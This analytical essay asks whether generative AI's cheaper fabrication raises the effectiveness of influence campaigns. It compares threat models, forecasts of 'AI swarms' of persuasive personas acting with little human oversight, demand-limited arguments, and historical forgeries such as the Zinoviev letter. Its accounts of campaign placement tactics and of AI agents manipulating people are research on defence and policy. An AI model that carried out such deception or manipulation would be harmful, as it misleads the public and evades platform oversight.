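# Does Cheaper Fabrication Make Influence Campaigns More Effective? AI Compared with Earlier State Forgeries

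## The claim that cheaper fakes produce more influence

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. The message may be true or false. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations by their concealment of "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Soviet intelligence officers called their covert political work abroad active measures, which included planted newspaper stories and forgeries. A forgery is a document, recording, image or website falsely presented as the work of a real person or institution.

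Forgery used to take skilled people, such as a writer fluent in the target's language or a technician who could copy a letterhead. Generative AI now does much of that work. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can draft a news article in seconds. Other models make deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, images or video of people or events. Cheap fakes, which people make without AI by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage to mislead viewers, already cost little before generative AI.

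Many people reason that because AI lowers fabrication cost (the cost of making false content, as distinct from the cost of getting it seen), campaigns produce more and better content and so influence more people. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) is a typical public statement of this view. It describes generative AI as making foreign disinformation "far more effective", and supports this with a remark by Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, that operators can now "develop and deliver" with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. Nakasone's remark is about production and delivery, so the claim about effectiveness needs separate evidence.

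### Threat models from 2023 to 2026

The most influential early version of this claim came out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts on AI and disinformation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) sorts the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, three categories taken from the disinformation researcher Camille François.

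- **Actors:** cheaper text attracts more propagandists, and firms that sell propaganda as a service gain from automating it.
- **Behaviour:** campaigns grow, costly tactics such as testing a message on one platform before using it on another become affordable, and new tactics appear, above all one-to-one conversation with a chatbot.
- **Content:** messages become more credible, because a model can supply the idiom and cultural knowledge that a foreign writer lacks. They also become harder to discover, because investigators often catch campaigns by their copied and pasted text.

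Under the model, each message would be more persuasive, and audiences would be exposed to the accounts for longer before anyone removed them. Goldstein and colleagues add that even an operation that investigators expose may also leave people doubting genuine sources. They call the whole exercise "inherently speculative".

They also work out when a language model saves money. Suppose a propagandist earns a wage w per hour and writes L_h posts in that hour, while a reviewer on the same wage checks L_r machine-written drafts, of which a share p is usable. If running the model costs next to nothing, a usable post costs w/L_h by hand and w/(p × L_r) with the model. The model is cheaper whenever

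L_r / L_h > 1/p.

If one draft in five is usable, a model saves labor as long as the reviewer can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. This condition is easy to meet, and easier with current models than with those of 2022. But the comparison leaves out the cost of putting a post in front of readers, although Goldstein and colleagues elsewhere count the ability to do so among the main limits on a campaign's impact.

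Nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, compared these predictions with a set of well-documented campaigns for Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks. Speed and scale had risen as predicted, but quality had not. They found poor grammar, watermarked profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters, and judged the earlier expectations "largely overstated". Engagement figures suggested that the campaigns still reached few people outside their own networks. The finding about quality may not last, since it describes what operators did with the tools of 2025. DiResta (2026), who also worked on the 2023 model, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

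The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, separates laboratory results from real-world results. Laboratory studies usually measure persuasive effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour compared with people who did not get the message, often in percentage points. By this measure, AI writing is roughly as persuasive as human writing. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved agreement by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. In another, with 25,982 participants and messages on policy issues, the figures were 9 points for AI and 8 for people. These results are often read as alarming, partly with reason, because AI text is cheaper and works as well. However, a campaign that switches from human writers to AI gains nothing per reader, so any gain in influence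 has to come from volume or reach.

Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or that it works better than human manipulation. According to fact-checking labels on social media, only about 1% of misleading content is AI-generated. The researchers' predictions have shifted from mass broadcasting to long, personal conversations with an AI system, where they expect people to be most open to influence. They cite research on flattery and emotional exploitation.

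The boldest prediction concerns "AI swarms". *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and work across platforms. The main danger it describes is a fake majority. People take cues from what their peers seem to think, so thousands of apparently independent accounts in agreement could shift opinion where one account could not. A second prediction is that people may trust all online speech less, retreat into private groups or fall silent once they realise that much of it may come from machines. Both harms, according to the paper, depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

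Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the 2016 Twitter operation of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to illustrate the limits of human labour, which they think AI can remove. Those limits plausibly explain the operation's pace and cost. They explain less well why so few users saw most of the content, because more posts from the same accounts would mostly have reached the same one percent.

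There is little evidence so far that many coordinated sources persuade people better than a single source with the same reach. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) simulated AI agents that wrote posts and voted on them, and found that many coordinated sources had no reliable advantage over one source at equal exposure. Simulated agents are a poor guide to people, but the design separates the effect of the number of sources from the effect of exposure. Coordinated sources might be persuasive because people see their messages more often, rather than because they look like a crowd.

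AI swarms are also still mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run operations at scale. They expect hybrids first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies translation, variation and volume. Swarms can directly reach only a minority of people there, because about 36% of the region's population used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news. But that minority includes journalists, politicians and religious leaders, who can spread a story to everyone else.

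### From fabrication to action

An item of false content has to pass through several steps before it changes anything. Someone fabricates it, and someone places it in a channel that the intended audience uses and trusts. Members of that audience then have to see or hear it (exposure). Some of them may come to believe it, and some believers may act. Most items fail at one of these steps. *IO Factory* (2026), another simulation project, notes that one message can matter differently "depending on source, path, repetition, and audience trust".

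AI acts most directly on the first step. Placing a fake can be a separate job. Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, invents a story, posts it online and has social media influencers spread it in communities that want it to be true, much as a marketing company would. Darren Linvill of Clemson University describes this method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Some researchers have proposed adding a "D", for distribution, to the "ABC" scheme of actors, behaviour and content, which had no separate category for this work.

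A rough formula puts the steps up to belief together:

effect = items made × people exposed per item × average persuasive effect per exposed person

Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign publishes 1,000 articles, 200 people read each one, and reading moves opinion by half a percentage point. The effect is 1,000 × 200 × 0.005, or the equivalent of 1,000 changed minds. If AI lets the campaign publish 2,000 articles, but only 120 people read each one and the effect per reader falls to 0.4 percentage points, the total effect falls slightly to 2,000 × 120 × 0.004, or 960, even though output has doubled.

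Such declines are easy to explain. Attention is finite, so a campaign's new articles compete with its old ones as well as with everything else online. An operator who picks the best outlets first has only worse ones left for the extra material. Higher volume also gives platforms more activity to detect. And where few people want the content to begin with, more supply brings little more consumption, a situation known as demand-limited. (In the opposite, supply-limited case, people would consume or act on more if it were available.)

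Persuasion per person can fall as fakes multiply. Extra items often reach people who have already heard the claim, and it has already persuaded those it was going to persuade. If the operator spends the savings on making more items and lets their quality fall, each one is less convincing. Readers who know that fakes are common may discount all of them, although creating that suspicion can also be the operator's aim.

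### The budget ceiling

Even if neither of those terms falls, free fabrication buys less than it seems to. Let an operator have a fixed budget B, and let each item cost k from start to finish. A share s of that cost goes on fabrication. The rest goes on accounts, hosting, advertising and people who pass the item along. The budget pays for B/k items. If fabrication becomes free, each item still costs (1−s)k, so the same budget pays for B/((1−s)k) items. The ratio of the second number to the first is

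1/(1−s).

| Fabrication as a share of cost per item | Items the same budget buys once fabrication is free |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times as many |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Real gains are smaller than these figures because fabrication rarely becomes completely free. If fabrication makes up half the cost and AI removes 90% of that half, the same budget produces 1.82 times as many items, rather than twice as many. An operator who makes the same number of items and promotes them more faces the same limit. If fabrication takes a share s of the budget B, making it free raises the money for promotion from (1−s)B to B, a factor of 1/(1−s).

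The ceiling depends heavily on s, the share of spending that goes to making content. Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. Where that holds, s is below one half and the ceiling is below two. Only operators who spend almost nothing on getting their content seen can reach large multiples, and each item they produce is likely to have few readers.

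Unlike cheap articles, swarms of AI personas would lower the cost of placement as well as fabrication if they can build their own followings and win a community's trust. This would change the calculation, which held the cost of placement constant.

### What the formula leaves out

The ceiling applies to an operator who makes the same kind of fake more cheaply, but AI may also make the fakes better. A post in fluent local slang can survive longer and convince more readers than a clumsy one, which raises the last two terms of the formula instead of the first. Speed also helps, because a fake that appears hours after the event it exploits may reach readers before any reporting does.

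The ceiling limits each budget, but cheaper fabrication can also increase the number of budgets, because a group that could never have paid a staff of writers may now run a campaign. Cost is only one reason to enter the business, though. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, said on a Lawfare podcast that a "collective fear of influence operations" helps explain why so many contractors now work in the field. Newcomers also compete with established operators for the same attention.

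The formula also works poorly for new kinds of contact. No propaganda service could afford to hold a private conversation with each of a million people, so there is no earlier cost to compare with the new one. The formula also leaves out placement that the operator gets for free. In October 2026, a likely AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A person who asks a chatbot about a rumour may trust the answer more than the post that started it.

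### Why effects are hard to measure

Much of what outsiders know about the success of influence operations comes from the people who ran them, who had reasons to exaggerate. Goldstein and colleagues, drawing on Rid's history of active measures, note that intelligence agencies inflated their results for bureaucratic gain. They could do this because nobody, including the agencies, could easily separate a campaign's effects from those of other events. Contractors who want their contracts renewed have the same incentive to exaggerate.

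Exposed operations are not a random sample either. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. As WDBO reported, Anthropic may also see an operation "while the operation is still being built", before it has any audience, whereas social media platforms find operations once posts are circulating. It is hard to guess which way the sample is biased. Clumsy campaigns are easier to catch, which would make the known cases look weaker than the rest, but investigators prefer to publish striking cases.

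Clicks and shares are the most common evidence that a campaign succeeded, but they are poor proxies for changed opinions. A better method compares people who were exposed to the message with similar people who were not. This is sometimes possible through a natural experiment, in which a real event changes one factor, such as which towns receive a broadcast, and leaves the rest unchanged. Influence operations seldom provide one, because operators pick grievances that are already spreading and audiences that already lean their way, so belief might have grown without the campaign.

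Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues at Clemson partly got around this problem by studying 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife, including a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had used the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy before Storm-1516 planted that story, so nearly every later use could be attributed to the campaign. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on the social network X. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that this can be as powerful as changing minds, since policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. The study measures conversation well, but it doesn't establish whether anyone who repeated the Cartier story thought less of Zelenskyy afterwards. The influencers had also taken the story to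 people who were ready to believe it.

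## The argument that demand, not supply, limits misinformation

Storm-1516's influencers took their invented stories to communities that wanted them to be true. Some researchers think most misinformation spreads this way, with people who want a certain kind of story finding it and nearly everyone else ignoring it. (Misinformation is any false or misleading content, including honest errors and commercial clickbait as well as influence operations.) On this view, AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but it was already plentiful, so not much should change.

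Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known version of this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published within a year of ChatGPT's release. They judged three common fears overblown: that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

### Quantity, quality and personalisation

More misinformation will reach more readers only if there was too little to meet demand, or if people wanted kinds they could not find. Simon, Altay and Mercier think neither is true. Even without AI, false stories cost little to make, and people have always been able to invent more. These stories are rarely behind paywalls, and most go unnoticed. Demand is also easy to satisfy because readers care less about the particular story than about the broad narrative it supports, so one story about a corrupt politician will do as well as another. Finally,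 AI does not increase the limited attention people have.

In its simplest form the claim is that

consumption = the smaller of supply and demand.

Suppose a group of readers has the time and appetite for 50 stories a month about corrupt politicians, and 5,000 are available. Ten times as many stories would not change how much the group reads. If only 20 were available, another 20 would double it.

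The argument's weak point is its assumption that one story will do as well as another, which may be true for readers but is often false for operators. Plenty of people wanted stories about Ukrainian corruption before Storm-1516 existed, but hardly any of them were talking about Zelenskyy and Cartier until someone made that story up. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) partly concede this point, accepting that misinformation shapes the specific form that false beliefs take, even if deeper attitudes produce the behaviour. An operator who only wants people to distrust politicians gains little from shaping the details, but one who wants them to believe a particular accusation against a particular president may gain a good deal.

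Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that higher quality, such as a professional tone or scientific-looking references, can make a source more credible. But forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't use it, perhaps because polish conflicts with other aims, such as looking authentic or being easy to follow. Most people would not notice better fakes anyway, because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI can also help reliable publishers.

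This last point leads to their most quoted number. Because misinformation is so rare compared with reliable content, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content before AI tipped the balance. The range is easy to reconstruct. If misinformation makes up a share m of the news that people consume, it draws level with reliable news only when its relative appeal has grown by a factor of

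(1 − m)/m.

The factor is 19 when m is 5% and 99 when m is 1%. Simon and his co-authors knew of no argument for such a large imbalance.

However, misinformation could matter well before it drew level with reliable news. If it tripled from 1% of news consumption to 3%, reliable news would still dominate, but the extra two points could matter in a close election or to the person the stories are about. The estimate is a good answer to people who predict that nobody will know what is true any more, but it is much less useful for judging whether one campaign can do damage.

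The third fear was that AI would write a different message for each voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that AI improves only the writing of targeted messages, not the separate systems that deliver them. Language models also have little information about individual voters, and earlier research found that targeting political advertisements by personality had small and inconsistent effects. Later experiments mostly support their argument. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but they found no statistically significant advantage for messages tailored to the reader over generic ones. Simon and Altay discuss this work in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a long update of the 2023 argument, part of which also appeared as *Generative AI and elections*. They warn that studies that ask people how persuasive a message seems report much larger effects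 than studies that measure what people think afterwards, partly because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with.

### Distribution as the bottleneck

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), they accept that AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce and may help foreign operators sound like locals. But they argue that getting a story into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that "generative AI does nothing to reduce this cost".

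Their example is a hoax from May 2023, when a Twitter account posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the story, but stock prices still dipped briefly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an old photograph of a bombing would have worked equally well, and that a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes. The account's blue check mark mattered more than the picture, because it made the account look like a news organisation. The mark had once meant that Twitter had verified the owner, but by then anyone could buy one, which lowered the cost of placing a fake rather than of making it. Several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed the post on.

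People often confuse the claim that few people want false stories with the claim that distributing them is expensive. Both imply that cheaper fakes alone will achieve little, but they predict different effects from cheaper distribution. If demand is limited, showing false stories to everyone would mostly annoy the people who don't want them. If distribution is the obstacle, a forger who got a story into a widely read newspaper could convince many people who had never looked for one.

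In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) put more weight on demand than they had the year before. They argue that successful misinformation reaches people who already agree with its message. Such people are less sceptical of it and will sometimes share it knowing that it is false, so a crude edit is enough. People on the other side won't believe it however well it is made. Quality therefore makes little difference to either group, which would explain why cheap fakes have remained so common.

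The claim that AI leaves the cost of distribution untouched is less secure than it was in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that on TikTok and similar platforms an algorithm chooses what to show mainly by content, whoever posted it, and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. An operator on such a platform can post many videos and hope that one takes off. If each has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of n videos succeeds is

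1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each video has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a hit, 100 videos give a 9.5% chance of at least one hit and 1,000 give 63%. Cheaper fabrication therefore increases reach in this case, because an operator can make more videos instead of paying for distribution. The original argument did not allow for this. The odds would worsen if many operators did the same, since a feed has limited space, and a platform that catches one video from a batch may remove the others.

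The savings seem more modest when someone has to pay to reach voters. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate from two survey experiments that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The traditional methods were equally persuasive and currently scale better. Chatbots therefore save about a quarter to a half, even though the cost of writing the text has fallen almost to nothing.

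*Generative Propaganda* (2025) raises a different objection, criticising both teams for explaining the limited use of deepfakes through quality, cost and distribution. It emphasises the legal and reputational risks facing influencers, political consultants and other creators. To avoid those risks, creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of smearing an opponent. Social context then limited how well the content resonated and how many people it reached. This is a good explanation for consultants with clients to lose, but it applies less to a foreign intelligence service working under a false name, which has less to fear from a libel suit.

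### How few people consume false news

The demand argument depends on how much false news people consume, and Americans seem to consume very little. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem*, combined data on television, desktop and mobile use. They found that news of every kind made up at most 14.2% of Americans' daily media diet, and fake news made up 0.15%. Fake news was therefore about 1% of news consumption, which would explain the "100 times" end of Simon, Altay and Mercier's range.

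The consumption that does occur is concentrated among a few people. *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of people accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% for nearly 80% of the sharing. These people were older and more conservative than average, and they followed political news closely. A review by Budak and others, quoted by Simon and Altay, describes the audience as "a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out such information".

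Conspiracy theories are easy to find online almost everywhere, yet Simon, Altay and Mercier cite research showing that they are more popular in more corrupt countries. If supply is similar, people's circumstances presumably explain the difference. People who dislike vaccines are also much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, though this pattern alone doesn't show whether the dislike or the visits came first.

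The American studies behind these numbers identified fake news by its source, using lists of unreliable websites. Their low totals therefore count only the audience of those websites. They leave out people who read a state forgery in a reputable newspaper that printed it in good faith.

The other limit, familiar from economics, is that one cannot tell from how much of a good people buy whether demand or supply holds the quantity down. One would expect false news to have a small, loyal audience if few people wanted it, but also if platforms demoted it so that only determined readers found it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case in which supply or distribution changed while demand stayed the same.

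### Who saw Russia's posts in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines a real state campaign using a panel of nearly 1,500 Americans. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016, in October 2016 and again after the election. Because respondents had agreed to share their Twitter accounts, the researchers could count how many posts by Russian influence accounts had been available in each person's feed and compare that count with changes in the same person's answers.

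The 1% of users who accounted for 70% of the exposure were mostly strong Republicans. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats and independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Much of the other political material in these feeds was also partisan.

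The demand-limited view predicts this lack of any detectable effect on attitudes, polarisation or voting, since most of the material went to people who had already made up their minds.

The finding makes it hard to believe that these tweets moved large numbers of votes, but it is less conclusive than it sounds. The study did not assign exposure at random, and respondents may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. One percent of 1,500 people is 15, so the study had only a few heavily exposed respondents and could have missed a moderate effect on them. It also covered only Twitter, while the Agency was active on Facebook and Instagram as well. In *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Gregory Eady himself warns that other parts of the Russian campaign may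 have affected the election or Americans' faith in its integrity.

### Mercier's case that people are not gullible

Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people do not believe whatever they read, so a false story must do more than reach them to persuade them. He reasons from evolution that communication survives in a species only if listeners benefit from it on average. If early humans had believed everything they heard, liars would have exploited them, and listening would have stopped being worthwhile. So people must have evolved ways of filtering messages, which Mercier calls open vigilance.

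In Simon and Altay's summary, people filter a message by checking whether it fits with what they already know, whether good arguments support it, and whether its source is competent and means well. They usually give little weight to a message that fails these tests, so they err more often by rejecting true messages than by accepting false ones.

False rumours do spread, but Mercier explains this by arguing that many people hold such beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour circulated that leading Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington, and large numbers of Americans told pollsters that they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children he believed were held there. Some other believers left bad reviews online, which is not how people would usually respond to a kidnapping they really thought was happening. Mercier's distinction is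 persuasive for most believers, but a campaign meant to provoke an incident may need only one person who acts.

The field evidence on political persuasion also supports Mercier's view. In a 2017 study that Simon and Altay cite, Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their own nine experiments also averaged zero. In another study, researchers showed political advertisements to two million persuadable voters over eight months and detected only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no measurable difference in their knowledge, polarisation, turnout or view of the candidates.

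Commercial advertising does little better. A meta-analysis of consumer brands put the average short-term elasticity of advertising at 0.12, meaning that sales rose by about 0.12% when advertising spending rose by 1%. If that elasticity held for large increases, doubling the spending would raise sales by about 9% (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09). Political opinions are probably harder to change than brand choices.

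These results differ from those of the laboratory experiments in which AI-written propaganda moved agreement by more than 20 percentage points, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Laboratory participants read a text because researchers gave it to them, then say whether they agree with a claim that many had never considered. In a general election, voters already know the candidates, have a party, and hear from the other side every day. A forgery falls between these cases because it usually makes a new accusation about a familiar person. Evidence that ordinary campaign leaflets fail to persuade voters therefore does not prove that a shocking document would also fail.

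### Evidence that exposure changes behaviour

Other psychologists reject the conclusion that misinformation hardly matters. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, argue that misinformation is common enough to worry about if defined reasonably broadly, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier replied that it is mainly a symptom of mistrust and polarisation, which explain both why people accept false stories and why they behave as they do. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answered that causation runs in both directions.

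This reply weakens the demand argument more than it may seem to, because the simple formula treats demand as fixed. If false stories make people more mistrustful, and mistrustful people want more false stories, then supplying false stories increases later demand for them. An experiment that lasts a few weeks would miss this effect. But the effect may be weak, and a foreign state may not be able to start it with material that only partisans see.

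Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) made a more direct measurement in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to find out how different items about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used those results, crowd workers' judgements and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021, and weighted each link by its views.

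Items that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than the others, but they received only 0.3% of the views. Unflagged articles that cast doubt on vaccines reached far more people. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.3 percentage points per user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged items. In Scientific American, the researchers point to coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from reputable newspapers such as the *Chicago Tribune*. One *Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection had several times as many views as all the flagged items together.

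The total is a projection from experiments that measured intentions to get vaccinated, not actual vaccinations. Even so, it is strong evidence that media content can change minds outside the laboratory. It gives little support to the fear of cheap fakes, because the influential articles were accurate in what they reported and professional journalists had written them at ordinary cost. Their influence came from being published by large outlets and widely shared. In the rough formula from the previous section, exposure far outweighed persuasive effect per person.

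The clearest evidence that propaganda can change behaviour comes from radio, because hills and distance affect which towns can receive a station, and this creates natural experiments. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse reception before and after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Before 1933, the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. Once Hitler was in power, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and within weeks, at the last competitive election, the effect had reversed. Later, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews.

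But Nazi radio worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it reduced support for the Nazi message where antisemitism had historically been low. This is very close to what Mercier would expect.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the same approach for Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM urged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Later prosecutions suggest that more people took part in the violence in villages with good reception, and militia violence also rose in neighbouring villages. The study attributes about 10% of participation, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier concluded from interviews with perpetrators that direct pressure from neighbours and local leaders mattered more than the radio.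 The two findings are compatible, since the study's estimate leaves about 90% of participation to other causes.

Both radio studies are about wider distribution. Villages on either side of a hill differed in whether they could hear the broadcasts, but the cost of making the programmes was the same. The stations also had advantages that a forger with a language model lacks. German radio had the authority of the state, and listeners could learn from RTLM's broadcasts that the authorities would tolerate violence and that others were joining in. Radio also had few competitors in Rwanda, so supply was limited there, and the response to a new channel was large.

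### What the sceptics have revised

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that the main limit of their argument is that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. They cannot rule out larger harm elsewhere, although they think larger benefits are possible too. If misinformation is rare in rich democracies because journalists and fact-checkers work hard to keep it so, the argument is weaker wherever there are fewer of them. Kapoor and Narayanan think their own account fits best in polarised countries with close elections, where parties of similar strength have already given voters all the misinformation they want.

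In 2023, Simon and his co-authors stressed that AI would also help reliable publishers. By 2025, Simon and Altay assumed that cheaper and faster production helps the producers of misinformation proportionally more. Newsrooms are cautious with AI because a mistake could damage their readers' trust, whereas people who publish fabrications have little reputation to lose. Professional journalism is also better funded, so savings matter less to it. This change removes one of the premises behind the "20 to 100 times" argument, although Simon and Altay describe no imbalance close to that size.

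They also concede that AI content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", topics or places about which little other information circulates. They doubt that false content would outperform authentic content even there, but this is the least convincing part of the update, because a void may contain no authentic content to outperform. If someone invents a scandal about an obscure official, a search for the official's name the next day will mostly turn up the scandal.

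The 2023 paper set aside, as speculative, chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but they got their own section in 2025. Simon has since gone further, accepting in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the most advanced models can change people's opinions. He still expects little effect on elections, because messages have to reach people who are short of attention and wary of politics, and he now worries more about AI's effect on trust in institutions. He has moved from doubting that AI persuades people to doubting that persuasive AI will reach enough of them, so his argument now depends more on distribution.

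*Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (2026), by Altay, repeats the core of the demand argument, that people see less misinformation, and are harder to fool, than many suppose. Kapoor and Narayanan have turned to the medium-term future of AI, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Other political scientists have reached a position similar to Altay's. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes of opinion to remain difficult. But they think AI will have the most effect through actors with few resources, whom production costs used to hold back, and through states that build their preferred narratives into AI systems. For actors with few resources, the cost of fabrication may have been the limit.

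### What each view predicts

The two views have different implications for what would happen if only the cost of fabrication fell, and for forgeries made long before AI.

| What to look for | If demand is the limit | If supply is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises while the outlets stay the same | Total audience barely grows, and each item gets fewer readers | Total audience grows roughly in step with output |
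| Who sees the material | Mostly people who already hold the view | Many people who had not come across such claims before |
| Crude and polished fakes of the same story | Both do about equally well if the story suits the audience | The polished fake spreads further and convinces more people |
| A campaign shuts down | Its audience moves to similar material elsewhere | Its audience consumes less of such material |
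| Places with few other sources | The main exception, where extra content may find an audience | Large effects, but also clear effects in crowded media markets |

Difficulty in distributing forgeries is a third possible limit, and its prediction in the first row is much the same as that of limited demand. The two predictions should differ when a forgery gets into a large, trusted outlet. If demand is the limit, the outlet's readers should divide according to what they already believed. If reach is the limit, the forgery should also convince some readers who had no prior liking for its message, as the *Tribune* story apparently did with people who had been planning to get vaccinated.

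A failed campaign does not by itself favour either view, because operations fail for many reasons, and a successful one may have had both a cheap fake and a good outlet. The most informative cases are those in which only the cost of the fake or only the outlet changed. The best would be an operation that replaced its human writers with a language model but kept the same website, topics and promoters.

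## The Zinoviev letter of 1924: one forgery before an election

The Zinoviev affair is a useful early test because it involved very little fabrication. Someone forged a single letter, and almost every British newspaper reported it four days before a general election. Many Labour supporters have believed ever since that it caused their party's defeat.

Labour had formed its first government in January 1924, with Ramsay MacDonald as prime minister and foreign secretary. It had no majority and relied on Liberal votes. The other parties attacked the treaties MacDonald negotiated with the Soviet Union, which opened the way to a British guarantee for a £30 million loan. Then the attorney general dropped the prosecution of a communist editor who had published an appeal to soldiers not to fire on workers. On 8 October the government lost a Commons vote over the case, and MacDonald called an election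 for 29 October.

### From Riga to the *Daily Mail*

The letter was dated 15 September 1924 and carried the name of Grigori Zinoviev, president of the Communist International (Comintern), through which Moscow directed communist parties abroad. It contained instructions for the leaders of the Communist Party of Great Britain. They were to have their sympathisers in the Labour Party "strain every nerve" to get the treaties ratified, step up agitation in the armed forces, and prepare for revolution.

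Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, used British intelligence files and archives in Moscow to write the official history of the letter, FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business* (1999). She returned to the subject in a 2018 book. Alan Judd's review of that book, The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, gives the main dates. On 2 October, the Riga station of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) sent London an English translation it had received from an agent who has never been identified. The translation arrived on 8 or 9 October, depending on the account, just as the government fell.

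SIS sent copies to the War Office, the Foreign Office and Scotland Yard, with a note saying the letter was beyond doubt genuine. The service had made no effort to authenticate it, according to The Independent's *Official: Zinoviev letter was forged*, a news report on Bennett's findings. Bennett told the newspaper she doubted that Desmond Morton, the SIS officer who first received the letter, thought it was genuine, but said "he treated it as if it was".

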